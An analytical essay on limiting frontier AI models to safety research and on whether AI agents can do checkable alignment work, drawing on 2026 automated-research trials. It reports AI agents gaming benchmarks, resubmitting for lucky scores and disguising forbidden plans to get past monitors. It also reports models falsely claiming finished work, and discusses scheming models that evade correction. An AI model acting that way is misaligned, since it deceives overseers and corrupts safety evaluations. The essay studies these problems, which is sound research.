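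Dean Ball's main fear is a government monopoly. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), a podcast about his move to one of Anthropic's main competitors, he compares a society to an information-processing system in which everyone helps work out how to handle new capabilities. He says policy becomes brittle if a small circle of officials makes the decisions instead. Ball argues that wide use also protects against confiscation, because every bank, university and industry that relies on AI has a reason to resist it. The US government had just acted suddenly, imposing export controls on frontier models at about 90 minutes' notice, and users had lost access to Fable.

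A state that enforced a role restriction would need similar powers. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block models with dangerous hacking skills could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. That is encouraging for supporters of a restriction, but for Ball it would let officials he distrusts make more decisions.

However, wide use of released models has little effect on the decisions companies make before release, which Ball accepts will increasingly be the most important ones. A bank that rents this year's model, for example, has little say in what the developer does with next year's. Ball also does not oppose every slowdown. He is interested in having the US competition regulator state publicly that it would not treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel, as long as they do not use safety as a pretext for shutting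 out competitors.

Some safety-first advocates defend a company that keeps its best tools to itself. They argue that a careful developer with a large lead can slow down later and devote its computing power to alignment research. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a leading account of how the arrival of powerful AI could go well. But outsiders have to trust the developer to slow down, and until then a company that only wanted power would take the same steps. Transformer concludes that the argument should be about who makes the decision, whatever the company's motives, but notes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors also has drawbacks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) likewise objects less to Anthropic's decision than to its assumption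 that it was entitled to make it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more sympathetic to the company. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he argues that a developer may legitimately stop rivals from using its model to build competing ones, and that Anthropic's mistake was doing so secretly. He adds that the critics were comparing Fable with an unrestricted model that Anthropic would not have released, when the real alternative was the older model. But he also sees a tension in Anthropic's position. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for dangerously accelerating AI progress, yet it described the help rivals might get from it as a safety concern. If the model is risky because it speeds up AI research, Anthropic's own use of it carries some of that risk too.

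### Howard's reversed rule

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else has access to it. In the posts that Willison reproduces, Howard argues that the frontier then cannot advance "by definition", and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He does not want to slow self-improving AI, and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. The rule challenges companies that say they favour slowing down while using their best model to go faster.

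| Rule for the best model | Leader's own frontier capability work | Rivals' frontier capability work | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed, unless a filter mistakes it for frontier development |
| Howard's rule | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety-only use by everyone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The frontier would stop advancing only if nobody but the leader could build a better model. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some test and company B's scores 95. A may not use its model to develop the next one, but B may use A's model, which is a better research assistant than any B has built. If B then reaches 105, the frontier has moved and B is the new leader. B now has to stop using its best model for development, but A can use it to reach 110. The two companies could go on overtaking each other indefinitely.

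Company A could also keep working while B caught up, because Howard's rule covers only the top model. A's researchers could use their second-best model, much as OpenAI's did after the company restricted Astra. The rule would slow progress most if the leader were far ahead, because its rivals would need longer to catch up and its second-best model might be much worse than its best. If several companies were close together, the rule might even speed up progress.

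It would also increase a danger that both Clymer and Anthropic describe. Clymer expects the main new risk from models around the threefold mark to be that they speed up other researchers and so spread dangerous capabilities. In the Fable 5 documentation quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic worries about helping developers who would build similarly risky systems without similar safeguards. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic also does not want adversaries of the United States, whom Howard's "everyone else" would include, to use Claude to improve their own AI chips.

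Howard doesn't say who would check that the leader keeps its promise. Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, so a company could release its second-best model and keep the best for its own researchers. The rule would give it a strong reason to do so, since if it ranked first it would lose the use of its best research tool. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, which outsiders usually know about only through indirect signs. For example, Willison noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had risen to about $600 a day by late August 2026, after levelling off at around $150 earlier in the summer. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Even if he was right, outsiders can't tell from the spending what staff used the model for.

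An inspector with access to the company's internal records might be able to find out. Safety-only use would need the same kind of inspector, who could then hold the leader and its rivals to one rule. The rule would forbid all of them from doing frontier capability work and allow qualified people anywhere to do safety research. That would address Howard's complaint that the leader exempts itself. Ball would probably still object if the inspector worked for the government, and Lambert would still lose the best available tool for building open models.

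## The case against relying on AI helpers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think that any AI system able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use, whatever subject its developers assigned to it. If they are right, a company that used its best model only for safety research would still be running a system that could kill everyone. They therefore disagree with both supporters and critics of a role restriction, who mostly agree that AI should help with safety research and argue about what else it should do.

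### Too weak or too dangerous

In an online discussion in September 2021, one participant hoped to buy time by using AI only on well-specified problems, with human reviewers who understood why each action was good before approving it. Yudkowsky answered that people can do plenty with an AI too weak to fool them, such as generating pictures of cats, but nothing that would save the world. An AI that could design molecular machines would be powerful enough, he argued, but people could not make it safe by inspecting its designs, because they cannot work out everything that a set of DNA sequences will do.

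Two months later, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed whether alignment research might be an exception. Shah had summarised a suggestion by Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, that a fairly narrow AI could do better alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from how powerful the work is, however narrow the method, and that Ngo was in effect "asking for nonwet water".

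He thought the idea sounded plausible only because people left it vague, and he distinguished three things they might mean by it:

- The AI reviews the literature. This is safe, but if it were enough to prevent extinction, people should already be spending $50 million on human literature reviews.
- The AI helps translate the numbers inside a model into terms people can understand. Researchers were going to try this anyway. Yudkowsky had many such ideas himself and expected about 5% to work, or three out of 60. Even then, he said, people would mostly get better evidence that a model planned to kill them, with no way to change its plans.
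- The AI is far smarter than people and replaces today's methods with ones that are easier to align. This would be enough, but the AI would be lethal if its own goals were wrong.

Shah had the second kind of help in mind. He replied that researchers can use what they learn about how a model works to change it, for example by training it on cases designed to make it fail. He thought their real disagreement was about how hard today's kind of AI is to align.

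Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes, argues that restricting how a system is used cannot remove the danger, because the methods that best solve the problems people want solved also work on other problems. He writes that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving red cars also applies to blue ones. A rule limiting a system to safety research would restrict which tasks it is given but leave its ability to do other tasks intact.

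In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to AI of merely human ability. They write that such a system could not solve alignment and, if honest, would say so. In their view, the task needs an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, and people should neither build nor trust one before alignment is solved.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist outside MIRI, also doubts the plan. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he accepts that AI research is a narrower task than general intelligence and offers fewer opportunities for attack. He wants AI to do a growing share of safety research, but he does not expect companies to build an "AI scientist", have it solve alignment, and only then release a safe AGI.

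### One leap or many steps

The argument that weak helpers are useless assumes that the hard part of alignment cannot be broken into pieces they could manage. Yudkowsky's main reason for believing this is what he calls the first critical try. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to kill everyone, and the training must still work once the system is strong enough to do so, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

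Some alignment problems may appear only in stronger systems. A weak system, for instance, might gain nothing by pretending to be aligned, whereas a stronger one could pretend in order to avoid correction until it was ready to act. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem arises about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, half of them will still be to come. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a change in which a system's abilities suddenly begin to work across many new areas, while its alignment does not extend nearly as far.

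In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get the first critical try right, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He also expects AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements, at least in a small way, well before AI can double the pace of AI research. Shah likewise expects models' simple rules of thumb to develop gradually into real planning, and thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

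If progress is gradual, no helper has to solve the whole problem. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to the book, proposes starting with AI agents that people can trust with research tasks that take about a year. These agents would build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which would build the next. The work would become harder to check at every step, but more AI labour would be available to check it. In a passage quoted in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly complains that the book skips the period in which people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models.

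A long chain of helpers has weaknesses of its own. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 36% chance of surviving fifty. Human checks could improve those odds for as long as people can follow the work. The steps may also pose different kinds of problems. For example, a system that has learned to stop models from making up facts may not know how to stop them from flattering users. The first helper also has to be aligned, and the fact that it has done no harm is not enough to show that it is.

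As described earlier, Carlsmith replies that aligning a helper as good as the best human researchers is no harder than aligning a superintelligence without AI help. This is a strong argument against anyone who plans to do the latter. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that present methods will fail at both tasks and that people should attempt neither.

Developments since 2021 favour the view that there are many steps. Yudkowsky granted that year that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence, though he was not sure this would help. Models now carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, and in Anthropic's trial a weaker model repaired a stronger one's alignment. There is therefore more useful work between a literature review and a complete solution than his three versions suggest. But all of this work took place at capability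 levels where people could survive a failure, so it does not show that the steps continue past the dangerous point. Whether people would notice the errors in such work is a separate question.

Part of Yudkowsky's case against weak helpers is that they would not stop rivals from building dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin* he says that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He therefore wants the first aligned AGI to perform a "pivotal" task, one that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, and any AI that could do that would be dangerous.

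A helper would need such power only if nothing else restrained the rivals. If an agreement held them back, a weaker system could use the extra time for research without having to defeat them. In a discussion of *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, one of its writers agreed that slow, gradual progress would improve the chances of controlling imperfect AI while using its work, but was more pessimistic than the commenter who raised the point, because progress might be too fast and the work too sloppy.

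### Whether skill at research brings aims of its own

The other half of the dilemma is that an AI able to do important research will be dangerous even if it works only on safety. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, discussed this with Soares over several months and published a summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous. Karnofsky thinks the danger is possible but much less likely under at least some training methods.

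Difficult research rarely goes to plan. When an approach fails, a good researcher looks for another way to reach the same goal. Training an AI to do research would strengthen this habit, which works on any kind of obstacle. The worry is that an AI could use it to get around human supervision if it were pursuing something its supervisors would not allow.

Suppose researchers ask an AI to make models corrigible, meaning that the models let people correct them or shut them down. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. If the AI discovers that the goal is impossible as stated, it has to choose the best substitute. An AI whose aims differ slightly from its developers' could choose a substitute that suits its own aims, and people might not notice.

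In the September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that an AI could in principle be superhuman at designing proteins, yet be worse than people at manipulating others and have no wish to improve itself. But he doubts that training can reliably produce one. He compares it to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but the general skill would probably override it on new ones. He thinks an instruction to accept human control would fail in the same way, because staying in operation and keeping one's options open are useful for almost any goal.

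But being able to plan is different from having plans of one's own. Shah agrees that an AI needs this kind of planning to do high-impact work, but says it is frightening only when it serves a bad goal. He thinks there is a fair chance that the goal will be good enough to avoid catastrophe without much alignment effort. Yudkowsky answers that training corrects abilities more reliably than goals. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so training can correct the beliefs. But if its goal produces the right behaviour in training and would lead to disaster elsewhere, nothing in training exposes the error.

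This is a reason for serious concern, but it doesn't show that the bad outcome is nearly certain. In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary methods of training a capable, goal-directed AI would produce a schemer. That risk is far too high to accept casually. But his estimate also leaves a substantial chance that a strong helper would do the work people gave it, a possibility that Yudkowsky's dilemma more or less rules out.

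### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI's recent work in mathematics tests how far research ability can go before it becomes catastrophic. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

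These results count against the idea that an AI must be able to take over the world before it can do research that the best human experts cannot. But in a 2021 passage introducing Yudkowsky's discussion, Soares wrote that really good theorem-proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". If he was right, the proofs are a sign that the dangerous systems are close.

Mathematicians can also have a computer check an AI's proof, an advantage that most alignment research lacks. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. But they do not have to trust the AI that found the proof, and the result would stand even if that AI had aims of its own.

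The computer scientist Steve Omohundro hoped to use the same advantage for safety. In the 2021 discussion he pointed out that an early AI system could already prove 56% of the theorems in one large library, and that a 500-line program could check the proofs. He expected similar systems soon to prove whatever human mathematicians could prove in a day. Developers would then set provable limits on what an AI may do, and build hardware that would not run software without a proof that it would stay within those limits.

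Theorem-proving has exceeded his forecast, but Yudkowsky's objection was that nobody knew what safety theorem to prove. Researchers can prove a limit on the rounding errors in a model's calculations, but those errors were not what made AI dangerous. Omohundro's example was a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Engineers can describe the robot, the building and the program exactly, but nobody has a comparable description of a model that does not deceive its overseers.

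An AI mathematician could therefore make some safety work much faster, such as proving that the software around a model has no security holes. It could help much less where the hard part is defining safety. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that this is a problem for organisations too, because without a mature science of AI it is prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones.

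### Byrnes on leaving safety to the endgame

Even if helpers are useful and safe, they may arrive too late. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean the safety work that remains when people are about to build, or are already running, AGI that could escape their control. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he accepts that some work has to wait until then, since nobody can test code before it exists. He disputes the argument that researchers should leave more of the work until then because they will know more about AGI and have early versions to study.

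Byrnes replies that AI helpers will also be in a hurry, since someone less careful may release a dangerous system first. Hiring ten times as many people does not make most work ten times as fast. New concepts can take years to develop and years more to be accepted, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Finding a fault does not mean knowing how to repair it, and a hasty repair might only teach a deceptive system to hide better. There will also be no time to discard the whole design and start again, if that is the right answer.

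AI labour removes some of these difficulties, and if AI systems think faster than human researchers, even work that must be done in sequence may take less time. But governments and company boards would still have to understand the results and agree to act on them. This is a problem for Clymer's plan to make most safety progress in a short burst near the end. The company might learn during the burst that its approach was wrong from the start, just as its rivals were finishing their own systems.

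A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a reason to want the endgame sooner. If three companies have the best models and one of them concentrates on safety, about a third of automated research might be safety research. If the endgame starts two years later, when five more developers have caught up and care little about safety, the share might be an eighth. The commenter acknowledged that this rests on many assumptions, including that early systems can do useful alignment research at all. A rule requiring every developer to reserve a share of its automated research for safety would secure the same proportion without bringing the danger forward.

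Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) also calls for a policy response. Byrnes would avoid anything that brings AGI closer and use the remaining years for safety research that people can already do.

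## Whether AI helpers do useful safety research that people can check

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI helpers to be either too weak to matter or too dangerous to use. In 2026 several research teams measured what current helpers can do. The results depend heavily on how people can check the work, which is also how Carlsmith divides up alignment research:

- A measurable target is a number that should go up or down, such as how often a model lies in a standard test. People only have to ask whether it moved.
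- Normal science consists of experiments that people have to judge. They ask whether the design was sound, what the result means and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because people have reliable ways of checking proofs.
- In conceptual research, people can only think an argument through. Examples are identifying new ways in which AI could become dangerous and putting together a developer's overall case that a model is safe.

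The division between normal science and conceptual research depends on how well people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith has greater doubts about conceptual research because people have a poor record of settling disputes in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

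### A weak model teaching a strong one

In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, nine Claude agents far outscored two human researchers on a task with a measurable target. In this task, a weak model stands in for human supervisors and labels training examples, many of them incorrectly. A stronger model then learns from those labels. With a good training method, the stronger model learns the intended task despite the errors and outperforms the weak one.

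Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could be right 80% of the time. If the strong model is right 70% of the time after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap. In this example, the human researchers' result of 0.23 would mean the strong model was right about 65% of the time, and the agents' 0.97 would mean it was right about 79% of the time.

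The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned the score. The researchers gave every agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps than when they could try a quick experiment before committing to a long one.

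The comparison with people favours the agents in some ways. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours in total, compared with 800 for the agents. The agents' work still cost only about $18,000. The trial is therefore better evidence that agents can search widely at low cost than that they have better ideas than people.

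Some of the agents' ideas were unusual. One method, which scored 0.75, kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model grouped the examples internally. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, which supports Leike's view that checking research is easier than producing it. But the researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

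The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, about twice the human result there. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was unsuccessful, with a gain of only half a point. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in that test the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tested on the production model. They suspect they elicited the production model's own judgements too crudely. One failed test doesn't settle whether such work transfers to production models, but this kind of test matters most to a company with a real model to align.

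The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, the student was supposed to learn from the teacher's labels which programs worked, but agents ran the programs instead. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents kept finding new ones after each round of fixes.

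With unlimited submissions, an agent that sees its score after every attempt also gradually fits its method to the test, so the 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. The results on mathematics and coding are a better guide.

### Repairing ten known failures

In August 2026, Anthropic's agents moved from a stand-in problem to failures that real models have. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them work on ten such failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts, leaks of private information and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it instead of doing what they want. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 studied the published research, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each method had about half an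 hour of training on one chip.

The agents' score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On every benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the shares is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but would score zero here. The agents therefore could not do well by concentrating on the easy tests. The researchers also made several further checks:

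| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks that the agents worked on | A method that does not reduce the failure | Agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure |
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | A method that fits only the known tests | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour | A method that works on benchmarks but not in conversation | Better on almost every failure |
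| A model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | A method that works only on one small model | The gains held |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following | A model that is safer but less useful | No collapse, but instruction-following got worse for all ten |

The methods could substantially reduce instruction-following. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, reports that instruction-following scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures. These methods passed the study's check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The later version says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and its title omits "reliably".

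The agents also outscored 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method beat the best of those proposals by only 20%. The people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

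Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) had called proposing research directions the only meaningful role people played in the April trial. By August, agents no longer needed that help on problems like these. But people still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and without a benchmark the agents would have had no score to improve.

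In the most important test for building a chain of helpers, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On Petri, the repaired model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 built about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. Anthropic describes the repair as about 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure.

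Several details make the result less striking. The helper was barely weaker than the model it repaired, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Sonnet 5 worked directly on improving the Petri score, which was an independent test in the main experiments. The repair covered only ten failures, whereas production training must handle many more, and nobody tested whether the repair would last through further reinforcement learning. Still, the helper saved a great deal of human work on failures that people already know how to measure.

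This time the researchers had prepared for cheating. The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they could not recover the answers one by one. They also had to describe each method in writing before training, and automated monitors compared the description with the code. Afterwards, another monitor searched the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%).

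In 26 of those cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten they made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past review. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. These counts include only the cases that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

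### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work closer to what Carlsmith calls normal science. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original researchers to review what it wrote. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the AI model and a separate budget for chips.

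The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

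The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than changing the research. AI may therefore be better at criticising research than at doing it, which would help people check AI work. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

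Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw much the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. The agents did not hide or misrepresent their results, and the experts had little trouble seeing what was wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who has to check such work.

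If people's main job is to choose the measures, it matters whether agents could do that too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study led by Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for testing other research agents. A useful benchmark has to be fair and solvable but still hard for the best models. When the agent chose everything itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which made it almost useless for finding out what such models cannot do.

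Detailed human direction helped agents a great deal in building a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms. The version for which a person wrote full instructions and selected the source material was harder. Opus 5 scored only 66 on it, compared with 83 on the version built from a one-sentence instruction. Each version had just ten tasks, and the 83 comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that agents still need people to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it.

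How much a role restriction can achieve depends partly on whether people can check the research. In the example of the company with 1,000 copies of a model, the safety team can use most of them well only if it has many well-defined problems or enough people to judge open-ended work.

### How honest work could produce a false safety case

A company cannot avoid conceptual work when it decides whether its next model is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could lead it to the wrong decision even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. (A helper might also do bad work on purpose or hold back good work, but their argument does not depend on this.)

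In one imagined programme, each model helps people produce an overall safety assessment of the next model, including an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A mistake at any stage can therefore affect all the later stages.

Some of the judgements in such an assessment have no clear criteria. People can judge correctly without them, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The problem is judgements in which people make systematic errors, and Bowkis and colleagues identify two. One is what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in real use, because nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. The other is how much confidence many connected pieces of evidence justify together.

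Training on human approval can make consistent mistakes worse. Suppose reviewers tend to trust an honesty test if it is long and varied. Agents trained on their ratings will learn to write long, varied tests, whether or not the tests catch lies. Reviewers will remove the errors they see, leaving those they are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Because agents produce so much work, reviewers will have less time for each piece.

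Current models sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can catch such cheating fairly easily, but it may be harder to catch in work with no clear right answer.

The errors are also likely to be correlated. Copies of one model share the same weights, training data and rewards, whereas researchers at different institutions have different backgrounds and often disagree. A copy that checks another copy's work may well miss its mistakes, so people who treat the copies' findings as independent will be far too confident in them.

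A false assumption shared by several tests can make a company greatly underestimate the risk that a model is scheming. Suppose that a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and that agents test it in ten different ways. An honest model always passes each test, and a scheming model passes each with 50% probability. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption and any model would pass them. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. A company that treated the tests as independent would therefore underestimate the danger about ninetyfold, even if no single test contained a visible error.

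Other sciences usually correct such mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea because of later experiments and theory. That mistake delayed their work, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they have not measured how often it would. Human research also has blind spots and shared assumptions, so the important claim is that errors in AI work will be harder to find. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found such errors easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. Few reviewers of a safety assessment will know every part of it that well.

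Chen and colleagues argue that repairing known failures is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks that people set in advance determine whether a repair works. This is a good argument about the repairs themselves, but someone still has to judge, without a benchmark, whether good results on ten known failures justify releasing a model.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at such judgements, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they couldn't confirm that it had without being able to judge the harder task. They could also break a hard judgement into easier pieces, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Someone would then have to combine the pieces, and existing methods don't handle correlated errors between them well.

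### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a central obstacle, but he is more hopeful. He thinks building a trustworthy helper may require mostly experimental work, which people judge fairly well. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside a model, alter it and repeat a test at computer speed. He also expects companies to invest heavily in better ways of evaluating AI work, because they will need them to automate drug discovery or business planning.

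His main proposal is to use automated experiments to find better ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then test whether people outside the field can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help readers spot them.

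People can also judge the process that produced a piece of work. A manager may be able to find a programmer's accidental bugs but not bugs the programmer has hidden. The manager's review is still useful if there is good reason to believe the programmer is honest. Similarly, people might rely on AI research they cannot fully check if they understood how the system behaves on similar research they can check. They would need to be confident that its behaviour will stay the same on the harder work, which is the point Bowkis and colleagues consider unresolved.

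A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can eventually measure the success of capability research by objective results such as revenue, and they can retry failed experiments. Alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent. Carlsmith accepts much of this, including that a flawed safety case might leave no second chance. If the objection is right, safety research would fall behind capability research even if both received equal amounts of AI labour. To keep up, it would need a larger share, or capability research would have to slow down.

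### Results that would move each side

Supporters of AI helpers would have reason to lose confidence if the agents' repairs kept failing on production models or wore off in later training. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which an AI system hides errors in a body of research and reviewers try to find them with AI assistance. It would be more serious if the reviewers regularly approved work containing an error that reversed its conclusion, because more AI labour would then mostly add false confidence.

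Other experiments on the same list could reassure critics who doubt that people can check the work. One would give agents the records of a research project whose outcome the experts know but the agents do not, and compare how well agents and people continue it. Another would test whether non-experts with AI assistance can judge specialist work as accurately as specialists do. A third would have agents forecast sets of connected events, to show whether they can combine correlated evidence without becoming overconfident. A repeat of the test by Kirgis and colleagues would also provide substantial evidence if it produced a paper that the original researchers would accept.

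None of these results would do much to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, who already expect safe systems to succeed at modest tasks. They would have more reason to reconsider if a safe system made progress on a problem with no benchmark, such as designing an agent that accepts being shut down, and outside researchers could confirm that the solution was sound.

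## Whether safety research can be kept apart from capability research

AI helpers may do sound safety research and still bring dangerous systems closer, because other people can use the same work to make AI more capable. Dual-use leakage is the part of safety work, or of a safety assistant's skill, that also advances capabilities or helps misuse. It happens in three ways:

- Developers use the results of safety research to build stronger or more useful models.
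- An assistant that is good at safety research has skills that work just as well for capability research.
- Methods that make AI systems do what their operators want also serve operators who want to do harm.

A role restriction limits only how people use the assistant's skills. It doesn't stop the pretraining team from reading the safety team's findings, or a censor from using a published method.

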